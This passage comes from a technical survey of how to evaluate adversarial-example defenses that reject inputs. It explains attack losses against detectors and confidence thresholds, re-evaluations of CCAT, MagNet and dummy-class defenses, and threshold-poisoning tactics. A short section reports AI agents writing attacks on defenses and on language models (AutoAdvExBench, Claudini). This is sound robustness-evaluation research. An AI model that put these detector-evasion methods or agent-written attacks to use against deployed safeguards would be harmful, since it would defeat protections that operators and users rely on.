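L(x′, y) = max_{t≠y} min( label margin for t, acceptance margin for t ).

The order of the maximum and the minimum matters because a single wrong class must have both a good label margin and a good acceptance margin. If the objective checks the two margins separately, different classes could satisfy them. For example, if the classifier labels an image "dog" but only the deer detector accepts it, a defense with one detector per class still rejects the image.

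Even the correct formula can be hard to optimise. If "dog" leads for the first thirty steps and "deer" then overtakes it, the changes that made the image look like a dog have wasted part of the budget. A multi-targeted attack avoids this by keeping the target, its detector and its thresholds fixed for the whole run.

Attacking every wrong class separately takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. With many classes, an evaluator may have to target only the few wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities. Leaving classes out can only weaken the attack, so the evaluator should report how many they targeted.

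### The case of asymmetrical adversarial training

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) proposed a defense with one detector for each class. A dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to clean pictures of dogs and low scores to all other pictures, including ones an attacker has altered to raise the score. The training is asymmetrical because only pictures from the other classes are attacked.

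Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. Their integrated classifier takes a label from an ordinary network and passes the image to the detector for that label, which rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. Their generative classifier uses only the detectors. It returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

They tested the defense by attacking a single CIFAR-10 detector with 500 PGD steps instead of 20, which hardly changed how well it separated clean images from attacked ones. They also wrote attacks on the whole system, because on MNIST the integrated version caught every adversarial example made by attacking the network alone.

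Their first attempt at a combined loss got stuck. Following Carlini and Wagner, they added a "detected" class to the network with the logit (1 − h) · M, where h is the highest score from any wrong-class detector and M is the network's largest logit. During the search, the largest wrong-class logit kept changing sign while h stayed far below zero, which means the image was still detected. The formula suggests why the search got stuck. When h is negative and M is positive, the extra logit is larger than M, so the image correctly counts as detected. If M drops below zero, the extra logit becomes smaller than M, and the loss counts the image as accepted even though the detector scores haven't changed.

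They replaced this with a loss in two stages, which the attacker maximises:

- While the network still gives the true label y, the loss is max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.
- Once the label is wrong, the loss is max_{i≠y} h_i, the highest score from any wrong-class detector.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that Yin and colleagues "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected the defense to hold. They found a flaw in the second stage. Its loss increases when any wrong-class detector gives a higher score, but the integrated classifier uses only the detector for the label the network returned.

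Suppose the threshold is 0, the network classifies an image as a dog, and the dog and deer detectors output −2 and −1. The loss is −1. Raising the deer score to 3 raises the loss to 3, but the defense still rejects the image because the dog score is −2. Raising the dog score to 0.5 instead would break the defense, even though the loss would be only 0.5. Any part of the budget used to raise the other detectors' scores is wasted.

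For the generative classifier, Yin and colleagues used max_{i≠y} h_i alone as the loss. Suppose the true class is cat, with a score of 2, and dog has a score of 1. If the attack adds 3 to every score, the loss rises from 1 to 4, but cat still leads 5 to 4, so the prediction doesn't change. This can happen with any budget, so the loss is not consistent.

An obvious repair for the integrated classifier is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the current label. Tramèr and colleagues decided against it because the label could switch from one wrong class to another halfway through, which would waste the work done so far. They fixed a target t instead:

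L_t(x′) = z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i

L(x′, t) = L_t(x′) if L_t(x′) < κ, and h_t(x′) otherwise.

The attack first makes the network return t by a small margin κ, so that the label does not immediately flip back. It then raises the score of t's detector. It does not increase the network's confidence further, because the defense does not use it. The attack on the generative classifier has the same two stages, but with L_t = h_t − max_{i≠t} h_i. It runs 100 PGD steps for each wrong class.

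This loss can drop when the attack moves between stages, because logits and detector scores are on different scales. An image that is about to switch stages may therefore have a higher loss than one that already succeeds, so an evaluator should use the decision rule to choose the final image. Taking the minimum of L_t and h_t − τ would remove the problem, but with the optimisation drawback described above.

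On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the new attack cut the integrated classifier's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the generative classifier's from 55% to 37%. In their own tests, Yin and colleagues had measured an error of 53%, or a robust accuracy of about 47%, for the defended network of Mądry and colleagues. The generative classifier had seemed to beat that older method, but it did worse than the older method's 47% under the new attack.

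The training may share the weakness of the original attack. It teaches the detectors for the wrong classes to give low scores to attacked images, but does not teach the detector for the true class to keep its score high. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training every detector on attacked versions of each image might make the defense more robust.

Neither version's accuracy fell to 0%, so a stronger attack might still exist. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much lower figure unlikely, partly because the defense is simple and nothing in it should hide useful gradients. When an attacker with a very large budget maximises a detector's score, the attack produces a recognisable picture of that class, as researchers had also seen with other robust models. The attack is simple too, which leaves less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten random restarts lowered the accuracy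 by only one percentage point. This last check is useful evidence only because the loss now matches the decision rule. The defense has no mathematical guarantee, and 11% and 37% remain upper limits on its true robustness.

### What software can do without a hand-written loss

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack needs no tuning by the user. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts. Two are versions of PGD, an untargeted one that uses cross-entropy and a targeted one that uses a ratio of logit differences. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary of a target class, and the fourth searches without gradients.

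AutoAttack's four attacks all try to change the label, and none has a term for acceptance. If the evaluator gives AutoAttack only the classifier, it simulates an attacker who does not know about the detector. If the defense has an extra class for adversarial inputs, the evaluator can treat that class as one more label, but an untargeted attack then counts a rejection as a success. Even on defenses that never reject, a fixed suite can be weaker than attacks written for the specific defense. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and on two of those four it only partly succeeded, while the hand-written attacks broke the defense completely.

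*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for a loss suited to a given classifier. It chooses among targeted losses, untargeted losses and the difference between the two, computed from logits or probabilities. All of these losses use only the class scores, so an evaluator would have to add the acceptance margin.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could evaluate defenses comprehensively, because for any attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed suite of attacks, but a weaker one against using an AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it, as human experts do. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most image defenses is to have a person write some code and run it.

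*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write attacks on defenses. It used 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent had to run each defense, make it differentiable, take one gradient step to see whether the direction was useful, and then extend this to a full PGD attack. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value.

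Steps that detect and reject inputs are among the things that make a defense hard to differentiate, according to Carlini and colleagues. In the first round of tests, in March 2025, the best model on real code, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. In one failed attempt, the model replaced a component's gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack a useless direction. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

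In the conference version that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These models are now more than a year old, so today's agents can probably break more.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than thirty earlier methods, mostly by recombining parts of those methods. The researchers supplied the loss and the scoring script, and the agents improved the optimiser. *Claudini* argues that defenses should at least withstand this kind of automated search. If a defense can reject inputs, the score that guides the search has to count wrong answers that the defense accepts, not just changed labels.

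## Confidence thresholds and high-confidence adversarial examples

To beat a confidence threshold τ, an attacker has to make the model assign some wrong class t a probability of at least τ, which is also sufficient when τ is above one half.

### From a logit lead to a probability

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 can meet this condition, but not at its basic setting. Besides the distance term, it minimises

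f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t , −κ ).

The difference between the logits is negative once the target leads every other class, and f stops falling at −κ, when that lead reaches κ. Without this floor, the attack would keep widening the lead, which would require a larger change to the image.

At κ = 0, the search therefore ends on an image where the target class scores barely higher than the runner-up. When two classes nearly tie, each has a probability of at most about one half, so a confidence threshold of 0.6 rejects almost every image this attack produces. Carlini and Wagner call such images low-confidence adversarial examples. A larger κ gives high-confidence adversarial examples, which the model mislabels by a wide margin.

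The κ needed for a given threshold follows from the softmax formula. If the target leads each of the other K − 1 classes by at least κ, then

p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(zᵢ − z_t)) ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−κ)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ and solving gives κ = ln( (K − 1) · τ / (1 − τ) ).

| Threshold τ | κ that guarantees it with 10 classes | κ that guarantees it with 1,000 classes | κ that is enough with a single rival |
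|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | ln 81 ≈ 4.4 | ln 8,991 ≈ 9.1 | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 |
| 0.99 | ln 891 ≈ 6.8 | ln 98,901 ≈ 11.5 | ln 99 ≈ 4.6 |
| 0.999 | ln 8,991 ≈ 9.1 | ln 998,001 ≈ 13.8 | ln 999 ≈ 6.9 |

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the other classes tie for second place. Usually one or two of them hold most of the remaining probability, so a lead of 4.4 on a ten-class problem gives a confidence between 90% and 98.8%.

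Some networks divide their logits by a constant temperature T before applying softmax, and κ must then be T times larger for the same confidence. The size of the logits also varies between networks. In the 2016 experiments, defensive distillation raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. A lead of 4.4 means the same confidence on both networks, but it is a tiny fraction of the distilled network's usual logit range, so reaching it there should take much less extra distortion.

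On an undefended network, raising the confidence of an adversarial example probably takes only a modest increase in distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the path from a clean image to its adversarial example. If the true class's logit starts 10 above the target's and the difference changes at a steady rate, giving the target a lead of 4.4 takes about 44% more distance than reaching a tie.

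### Raising one wrong class within a fixed budget

When the budget is fixed, attacks usually maximize cross-entropy, which fails against a threshold, as in the cat example. Suppose the attack leaves the true class at 0.01 and three wrong classes at 0.33 each. The classifier is wrong, but any threshold above 0.33 rejects the image.

The gradient shows why the attack can stay stuck there. The derivative of −log p_y with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, so the gradient pushes all three logits up by the same 0.33 and keeps the tie. If the attacker maximises log p_t for one chosen wrong class instead, the derivative is 1 − p_t for the target and −pᵢ for every other class. The target's logit now gets a push of +0.67, while the other two wrong classes get −0.33 each, and the tie breaks at the first step. (The network turns pixel changes into logit changes, so a real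 attack follows these pushes only roughly.)

The right objective for a fixed budget is therefore the largest probability of any wrong class:

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} max_{k≠y} p_k(x + δ).

Stutz and colleagues optimise this in a single run that always raises the probability of the wrong class that is currently most likely. Chen and colleagues use a multi-targeted version, which runs a separate search for each wrong class k with log p_k as the objective.

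Neither version contains the threshold τ. Both search within the budget for the input that the model misclassifies with the highest confidence. An input misclassified with confidence 0.97 passes every threshold up to 0.97. Some rules also reject inputs when the model's confidence is too high, and against those an attacker has to aim for a range of confidence instead of the maximum.

A threshold on an ordinary network gives almost no protection against attacks that use this objective. Stutz and colleagues tested one with their 1% limit on clean rejections. At an L∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, their attacks produced an accepted wrong answer on every CIFAR-10 image that the defense could be made to accept. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs from Google Street View, the rate was 99.9%.

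### High-confidence examples against other detectors

A large κ also helps an attacker who cannot see the model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The share that fooled the second network rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

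These leads are far larger than any threshold requires, since κ = 20 already means a confidence above 99.99999%. The excess leaves room for the two networks to disagree. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the distillation test with 9,000 MNIST examples at each setting, and success peaked at κ = 50. Above that, it fell for all but the easiest targets, because examples with such large leads are hard to find even on the undefended network.

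Carlini and Wagner proposed that defenders test their defenses by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and showing that they fail on the defended one. Several detectors have not passed this test, including some whose rejection rule doesn't use confidence.

One of them relies on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the surrounding data spread out in. Ma and colleagues suggested in 2018 that adversarial examples have unusual LID values in a network's inner layers. Athalye and colleagues note that this work did not propose LID as a defense in itself, but they attacked it with high-confidence adversarial examples and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The attack probably worked because an image just across the decision boundary produces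 unusual activations in the inner layers, while one deep inside the wrong class produces activations much like those of that class's clean images.

Stutz and colleagues later got a similar result with two PGD attacks, one on cross-entropy and one on the largest wrong-class probability. Neither loss had a term for the detector, yet the LID detector's error on CIFAR-10 was 99.0%. The detector let through only 0.1% of images that started from random noise. It can evidently recognise inputs far from all real data, but that helps little against an attacker who starts from a real photograph.

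*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes a defense that relies on auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. A detector rejects the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, and on CIFAR-10 further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities before and after rebuilding. Images that pass go through another auto-encoder, the reformer, which is meant to remove small perturbations before classification. Meng and Chen trained the detectors without adversarial examples so that the defense would not depend on a particular attack. They claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the auto-encoders' parameters.

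That attacker can train substitutes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 auto-encoders of their own, separate from the 16 they gave the defender. They then minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ(Rⱼ(x′)) − z_t(Rⱼ(x′)), −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ).

Here Rⱼ is a substitute reformer, and Dⱼ is a substitute detector with threshold τⱼ. The middle term makes the classifier return the target after every reformer, and the last term makes every detector accept the image. Each detector's term stops at zero once the image passes that detector, so passing one detector by a wide margin cannot offset failing another.

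In their attack on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1, which means the wrong class's logit must lead every other logit by at least 1. With ten classes, this guarantees a confidence of only 23%. MagNet has no minimum confidence, so the lead serves only as a safety margin against reformers that the attacker has never seen. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, up from 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of auto-encoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected tuning to reduce the distances.

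### Training a network to lose confidence

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) tries to make a plain confidence threshold work by teaching the network to be less confident about attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give attacked images their correct label with high confidence, but Stutz and colleagues point out that attackers can often find adversarial examples just outside the perturbation budget used in that training.

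1. Take a batch of images and leave half of them clean.
2. For each of the others, use PGD to find the change δ within ε that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Replace the label of each attacked image with a mixture, ỹ = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for all K classes), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
4. Update the network with the cross-entropy loss on both halves.

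The exponent ρ controls how quickly the target confidence falls as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues set it to 10, which makes the fall steep. With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 100% on a clean image, 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and 10% when it uses half. At the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03, changing pixels by one grey level out of 255 lowers the target to 32%.

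Stutz and colleagues also give a small example in which ordinary adversarial training must fail. The only two possible inputs, x = 0 and x = ε, have different labels. Each is within the attack budget of the other, so adversarial training pushes the model to predict both labels confidently at each input. At best, the model gets the more common input right and the other wrong. If 30% of inputs are at x = 0, the error is 30% even without an attack. CCAT can label both correctly if λ is small enough at distance ε, and the formula above makes it zero there.

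For the evaluation, they wrote an attack that maximizes the largest wrong-class probability and added a backtracking rule, which takes a step only if it improves the objective and otherwise shortens the next step. The attack ran for 1,000 steps from the clean image and from ten random starting points. They combined it with other attacks, for a total of seven per norm, and kept the most confident wrong answer any attack found for each image. This was a careful evaluation by the standards of the time, and it used the right objective.

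Their error measure differs slightly from robust error with detection. It counts the images for which the attack finds a wrong answer that the defense accepts, then divides by the number of images for which the defense accepts at least one version within the budget. Suppose the defense rejects every version of 5 images out of 100, and the attack breaks 38 of the other 95. Their measure gives 38/95, or 40%, while robust error with detection gives 43% because it counts the 5 rejected clean images as errors.

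The CCAT paper claimed that the method's robustness would extend to attacks outside its training. On CIFAR-10, under an L2 budget of 2, CCAT's error was 52.2%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary adversarial training with the same kind of threshold. When the attacker could change only ten pixels, the errors were 23.0% and 72.3%. The paper did not claim that CCAT was best against the attack it was trained on, and at the training budget its error was 68.4%, compared with 59.9% for adversarial training. Before any rejection, CCAT mislabelled 10.1% of clean images and adversarial training mislabelled 19.4%.

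On SVHN, the best single run of any attack gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For a network with adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT is harder to attack. But an optimiser that often gets stuck would also produce this larger gap, because each run would find a few successes that the others miss. In that case, a better optimiser should find more.

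In a 2023 re-evaluation, Chen and colleagues trained CCAT networks with the original settings but allowed up to 5% of clean inputs to be rejected instead of 1%. They targeted each wrong class separately, trying three step sizes with 200 steps per run. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection was 43.7% under the backtracking attack and 27.7% under their own attack. Ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold had a robust accuracy of 50.0%.

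The next table compares CCAT with ordinary adversarial training in both evaluations. Each method has a confidence threshold, and lower errors are better. The evaluations differ in their thresholds, error measures and training recipes, so the useful comparison is between the two methods within each evaluation.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | CCAT, original evaluation | Adversarial training, original evaluation | CCAT, re-evaluation | Adversarial training, re-evaluation |
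|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, training budget | 39.1% | 48.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| SVHN, twice that budget | 53.1% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, training budget | 68.4% | 59.9% | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, twice that budget | 92.4% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

The SVHN results change the most. CCAT was clearly ahead in the original evaluation, with a 34-point lead at the doubled budget. This was strong evidence that its low confidence extended beyond the training budget. In the re-evaluation, that lead is gone. CCAT's robust accuracy at the doubled budget falls from 62.3% under the backtracking attack to 9.1% under the new attack.

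Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, but this matters little here because every additional success is an actual image that the attacked defense accepts and mislabels. It is less clear which change made the attack stronger. Their attack used 27,000 steps per image (nine targets, three step sizes and five random starts, at 200 steps each), while the backtracking attack as they ran it used 10,000. The defense's training may also explain part of the difficulty. It makes the network's output nearly uniform over most of the perturbation budget, and a search that shortens its step after every failure can easily stall where the output changes so little.

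The re-evaluation used only L∞ attacks, so it did not test the L2 and few-pixel results. Those results came from the same kind of optimiser, so they deserve the same doubt until someone repeats the experiments with a stronger one.

Because CCAT's confidence falls steeply, an attacker can also easily force it to reject an input. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that the total robust loss rises from 0.723 to 1.000 when rejecting an input changed by up to 5% of the budget counts as an error. Such a change is less than half a grey level, too small for an 8-bit image file to store. They found nearly the same result on MNIST, and CCAT's training targets give a reason to expect it.

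A confidence threshold adds little to ordinary adversarial training. Without rejection, the same CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 47.6%. The threshold raised this to 50.0% but also rejected 13% of clean test images. At twice the budget, robust accuracy was 10.8% without the threshold and 10.5% with it.

### The threshold as a target

A defender usually sets τ using clean images that the network did not train on. Among the images that the network classifies correctly, a chosen share should have confidence below τ. Stutz and colleagues used the last 1,000 test images and limited this share to 1%, which put CCAT's threshold on SVHN at about 0.6.

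With so few images, the threshold τ is only an estimate. A CIFAR-10 network that is right 90% of the time leaves 900 correctly classified images, and the nine with the lowest confidence determine τ. Because of sampling error, a threshold meant to reject 1% of correctly classified images could reject anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.7% of them. This matters when two defenses differ by a percentage point or two.

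If the defender moves the threshold, the evaluator should run the attack again. Suppose an attacker uses κ = 4.4 against a threshold of 0.90 and succeeds on every image. The search stops as soon as the lead reaches κ, so the model's confidence on these images is between 0.90 and 0.988. If the evaluator raises the threshold to 0.99 and reuses the images, the success rate drops from 100% to 0%. A new run with κ = 6.8 might succeed on all of them. The same applies to the MagNet attack, because its detector terms stop at the threshold and leave many images just inside it.

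Many papers report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the detection rate changes with the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. If the evaluator draws the whole curve from one batch of attacked images, most points on it come from attacks aimed at a different threshold. The area under the curve also includes thresholds that nobody would use, so Stutz and colleagues leave it out.

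An attack that maximises confidence within a fixed budget is less sensitive to the choice of threshold τ, since its objective doesn't depend on τ. If the defense rejects inputs based on confidence alone, one good run is enough to evaluate every threshold. If it also uses a second condition, such as a detector score, the best balance between the two depends on their thresholds, so the evaluator has to repeat the attack at each setting.

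For the same reason, keeping τ secret does little to protect a defense. An attacker with a fixed budget makes the wrong answer as confident as possible. One who wants the smallest change can aim for a stricter threshold than the defender is likely to use, though this adds some distortion. Against MagNet, for example, Carlini and Wagner set their substitute detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the real ones rejected 0.1%. An attacker who has a copy of the network and can see which inputs the defense accepts can also find τ by bisection. Ten queries at well-chosen confidence levels narrow it to within about 0.001.

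Some systems re-estimate the threshold from incoming data, since a new camera or a new group of users can change the normal range of confidence. This lets an attacker move the threshold. Suppose a service always rejects the least confident 1% of its last 10,000 inputs, or 100 of them. An attacker submits 100 junk images with a confidence of 0.3, lower than any input from ordinary users. The junk fills the quota, τ falls to just above 0.3, and an adversarial example with a confidence of 0.5 gets through.

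The attacker can also raise τ. If they add 10,000 easy images with a confidence of 0.999 to 10,000 ordinary inputs, the 1% quota grows from 100 to 200 rejections, all of which fall on ordinary users. This doubles those users' rejection rate from 1% to 2% without changing their images.

Network security researchers studied such attacks before adversarial images became a research topic. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a large network and retrains on recent data. An attacker can add extra traffic that widens the range the detector treats as normal, and later hide a real attack inside it. If the extra traffic grows slowly over several rounds of retraining, no single round looks suspicious. They countered this by fitting both the model of normal traffic and its cutoff with statistics that a few extreme values hardly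 affect. Kloft and Laskov (2010) then worked out the best attack on a detector that measures distance from a running average of past traffic, and how much that attack can achieve when the attacker controls only part of the data.

A defender can avoid the problem by setting τ only from trusted images, but must then collect new ones whenever the ordinary inputs change. If the system learns its threshold from users, a test with a fixed τ covers only part of the risk. The evaluator also has to let the attacker submit inputs before the attack, and state how many.

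## Separate detectors and extra adversarial classes

A confidence threshold uses scores that the classifier already computes. Other defenses train an extra classifier output or a separate network to recognise attacked inputs. The attacker then has to fool two learned functions with one perturbation, and evaluations of these defenses have often combined the two incorrectly in the attack objective.

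### An extra class for adversarial inputs

Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on N classes and made adversarial examples against it. They gave these examples a new label, N + 1, and trained a second model on the clean and adversarial images together. In the MNIST tests by Carlini and Wagner described earlier, this second model detected 98.5% of the examples made against the first and correctly classified about half of the rest.

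But the attacker had made those examples for a model that the defender no longer used. Attacking the second model directly always succeeded, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The attack needed no new loss, because a targeted attack already has to make the target class score higher than every other class, including the adversarial one. Keeping the parameters secret helped little. Examples made on a substitute model, trained on separate data, fooled the defended model 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither model had the defense. Grosse and colleagues made no claim about CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

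An untargeted attack whose loss only lowers the true class's score can change the label and still fail, because the network may choose the adversarial class, which counts as a rejection. That class's score is often the easiest to raise, since the defender trained the network to choose it for attacked images.

This mistake inflated the results of a recent defense. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each real class its own "dummy" class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. The network is trained to accept "dummy cat" as an answer for an attacked cat, and at test time the system turns "dummy cat" back into "cat". Grosse and colleagues' model would reject the image instead, but both defenses use an extra class to catch attacked images. At 8/255, adding dummy classes to ordinary adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74%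 to 58.61%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.8%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote down the condition that an attack on this system has to meet. With K real classes and the dummy for class y at position y + K, it is

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max_{i∉{y, y+K}} z_i < 0.

AutoAttack's objective is only to push z_y below the largest other logit, which can be the dummy's. The new attack instead maximises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy. The weight on the true class is α = 1/(1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))), recomputed at every step, so the class with the larger logit always gets more weight. The attack also checks the exact condition at each step and stops when the image meets it.

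With 100 steps, the new attack cut robust accuracy to 32.01%. A version that also tried specific wrong classes cut it to 29.52% with 1,000 steps. AutoAttack had used 4,900 steps and left it at 58.61%. The network had started at 46.74%, so the dummy classes had made it much less robust. Yu and colleagues also found that a gradual weight, with c around 2, worked better than a hard switch to whichever logit was larger. This fits the earlier point that following only the smallest margin can make an image move back and forth.

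### Merging a classifier and a detector into one function

Gong and colleagues proposed a similar defense in 2017 but left the classifier alone and trained a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. The classifier now has no adversarial class for a targeted attack to avoid, so Carlini and Wagner constructed one. Let Zᵢ be the classifier's logits and D the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the input. The merged function G has N + 1 outputs:

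- Gᵢ = Zᵢ for the N real classes
- G_{N+1} = (D + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ for the adversarial class

Suppose the classifier's top logit is 5. If the detector's logit is 0.4, the extra class gets 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the largest output, so G rejects the image. If the detector's logit is −0.4, the extra class gets 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is less than 5, so G accepts the image and gives it the classifier's label. The attacker can run the standard 2016 attack on G as if it were a single network. If G gives an image a real label, the classifier gives it the same label and the detector accepts it.

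The construction works only while the top logit is positive. If the top logit is −5, a detector logit of 0.4 gives the extra class −7, and G accepts an image that the detector flags. The first attack on asymmetrical adversarial training stalled because of the same kind of sign error. An evaluator can make the top logit positive by adding a constant to all the classifier's logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The evaluator can also set the extra class's logit to maxⱼ Zⱼ + D, which exceeds the top logit exactly when D is positive. If the defender's threshold is τ instead of zero, D − τ replaces D.

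Carlini and Wagner chose the product to keep G mostly linear, so that one value of their attack's constant c can work throughout the search. Gong and colleagues' detector had caught 98% of ordinary attacks on MNIST, but the merged attack succeeded against it every time, at a mean distance of 2.31.

It also beat the detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's inner layers. Evading the detector raised the mean distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.169 to 0.227, a 34% increase, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. The detector was already weak against attackers who ignored it. It had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of theirs, while rejecting 28% of clean images.

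The merged function can also fail. Carlini and Wagner tried it on a defense that measures how much the predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off, and the defense still caught 60% of their examples. That measure uses probabilities instead of logits, so its size varied too much for any one value of c to work. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the defense partly worked.

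### The weighted sum and perturbation waste

With a fixed budget, evaluators usually add the two goals together and minimise

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, g is the detector's score, which is high for suspicious inputs, and λ is a weight that the evaluator has to choose.

Metzen and colleagues tested their own detector with a version of this attack. At each step, they took the sign of each gradient and added the two signs with weights 1 − σ and σ, which stops a large gradient from swamping a small one. They allowed changes of one grey level out of 255 and tried eleven values of σ from 0 to 1. When σ was 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. An evaluator who tried only one value of σ could have missed this weakness.

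The right weight λ for the detector term is hard to find partly because it changes during the search. A clean image already passes the detector, so at the start the term is of little use and can slow progress toward the wrong label. By the time the image is close to being mislabelled, its detector score has often risen, and the term matters. If λ is too small, the search ends on a mislabelled image that the detector flags, and if it is too large, the image keeps its correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the acceptable range for λ depends on the adversarial example, which the attacker has not yet found. In the worst case, no single value works for the whole search.

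An attack must fool both the classifier and the detector. Perturbation waste occurs when it satisfies one of these conditions by more than necessary while the other remains unmet. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0, and the search ends on an image with a score of −3 that the classifier still labels correctly. Lowering the score from just below 0 to −3 used up perturbation budget that could have gone towards changing the label.

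On a plain classifier, PGD needs no weight because it limits the size of the change by clipping. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that clipping can't remove the weight when the attack must also pass a detector. Getting the wrong label and passing the detector are both complicated functions of the image, so whichever one the attack optimizes, clipping can't enforce the other.

### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

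Their solution is to work on one goal at a time. Selective gradient descent runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean image and choose a target class t.
2. Run the classifier on the current image x′.
3. If the label is not t, compute a, the gradient of the classifier's loss for t, and set d = a.
4. If the label is t, compute b, the gradient of the detector's score, and set d = b.
5. Update the image with x′ ← Proj(x′ − α · d), where α is the step size and Proj keeps the image within the budget.
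6. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The method has no λ, and once the classifier labels the image t, the attack uses no more of the budget on the classifier's loss. It keeps lowering the detector's score even after the image passes the detector, which helps against stricter thresholds. A later step can undo a success, so an evaluator should save every image that the full defense accepts as t.

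Selective descent struggles when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step then undoes much of the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. It computes both gradients every time and replaces d with

- d = a − (⟨a, b⟩ / ⟨b, b⟩) · b, if the label is not t
- d = b − (⟨a, b⟩ / ⟨a, a⟩) · a, if the label is t

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying the matching entries of a and b and adding the results. Bryniarski and colleagues use a projection symbol that can be read in two ways. On one reading, the step is only a rescaled copy of a, which would defeat the purpose. They describe the step as orthogonal to the other goal's gradient, and the formulas above have that property.

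Suppose an image has two pixels and doesn't yet have the target label, and let a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Then ⟨a, b⟩ = −3 + 1 = −2 and ⟨b, b⟩ = 2, so d = a + b = (2, 2). The table shows the approximate effect of a step of size 0.1.

| Step | Change in classifier loss | Change in detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective, −0.1 · (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Orthogonal, −0.1 · (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |

The orthogonal step gives up a fifth of the progress on the label and leaves the detector's score unchanged. It gives up more as the gradients become more opposed, and if they are exactly opposite, d is zero and the search stops. The score is guaranteed to stay unchanged only for small steps, because both gradients change as the image moves. Clipping can also break this guarantee, and so can keeping only the sign of each entry, as standard PGD does.

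### The honeypot defense and three others

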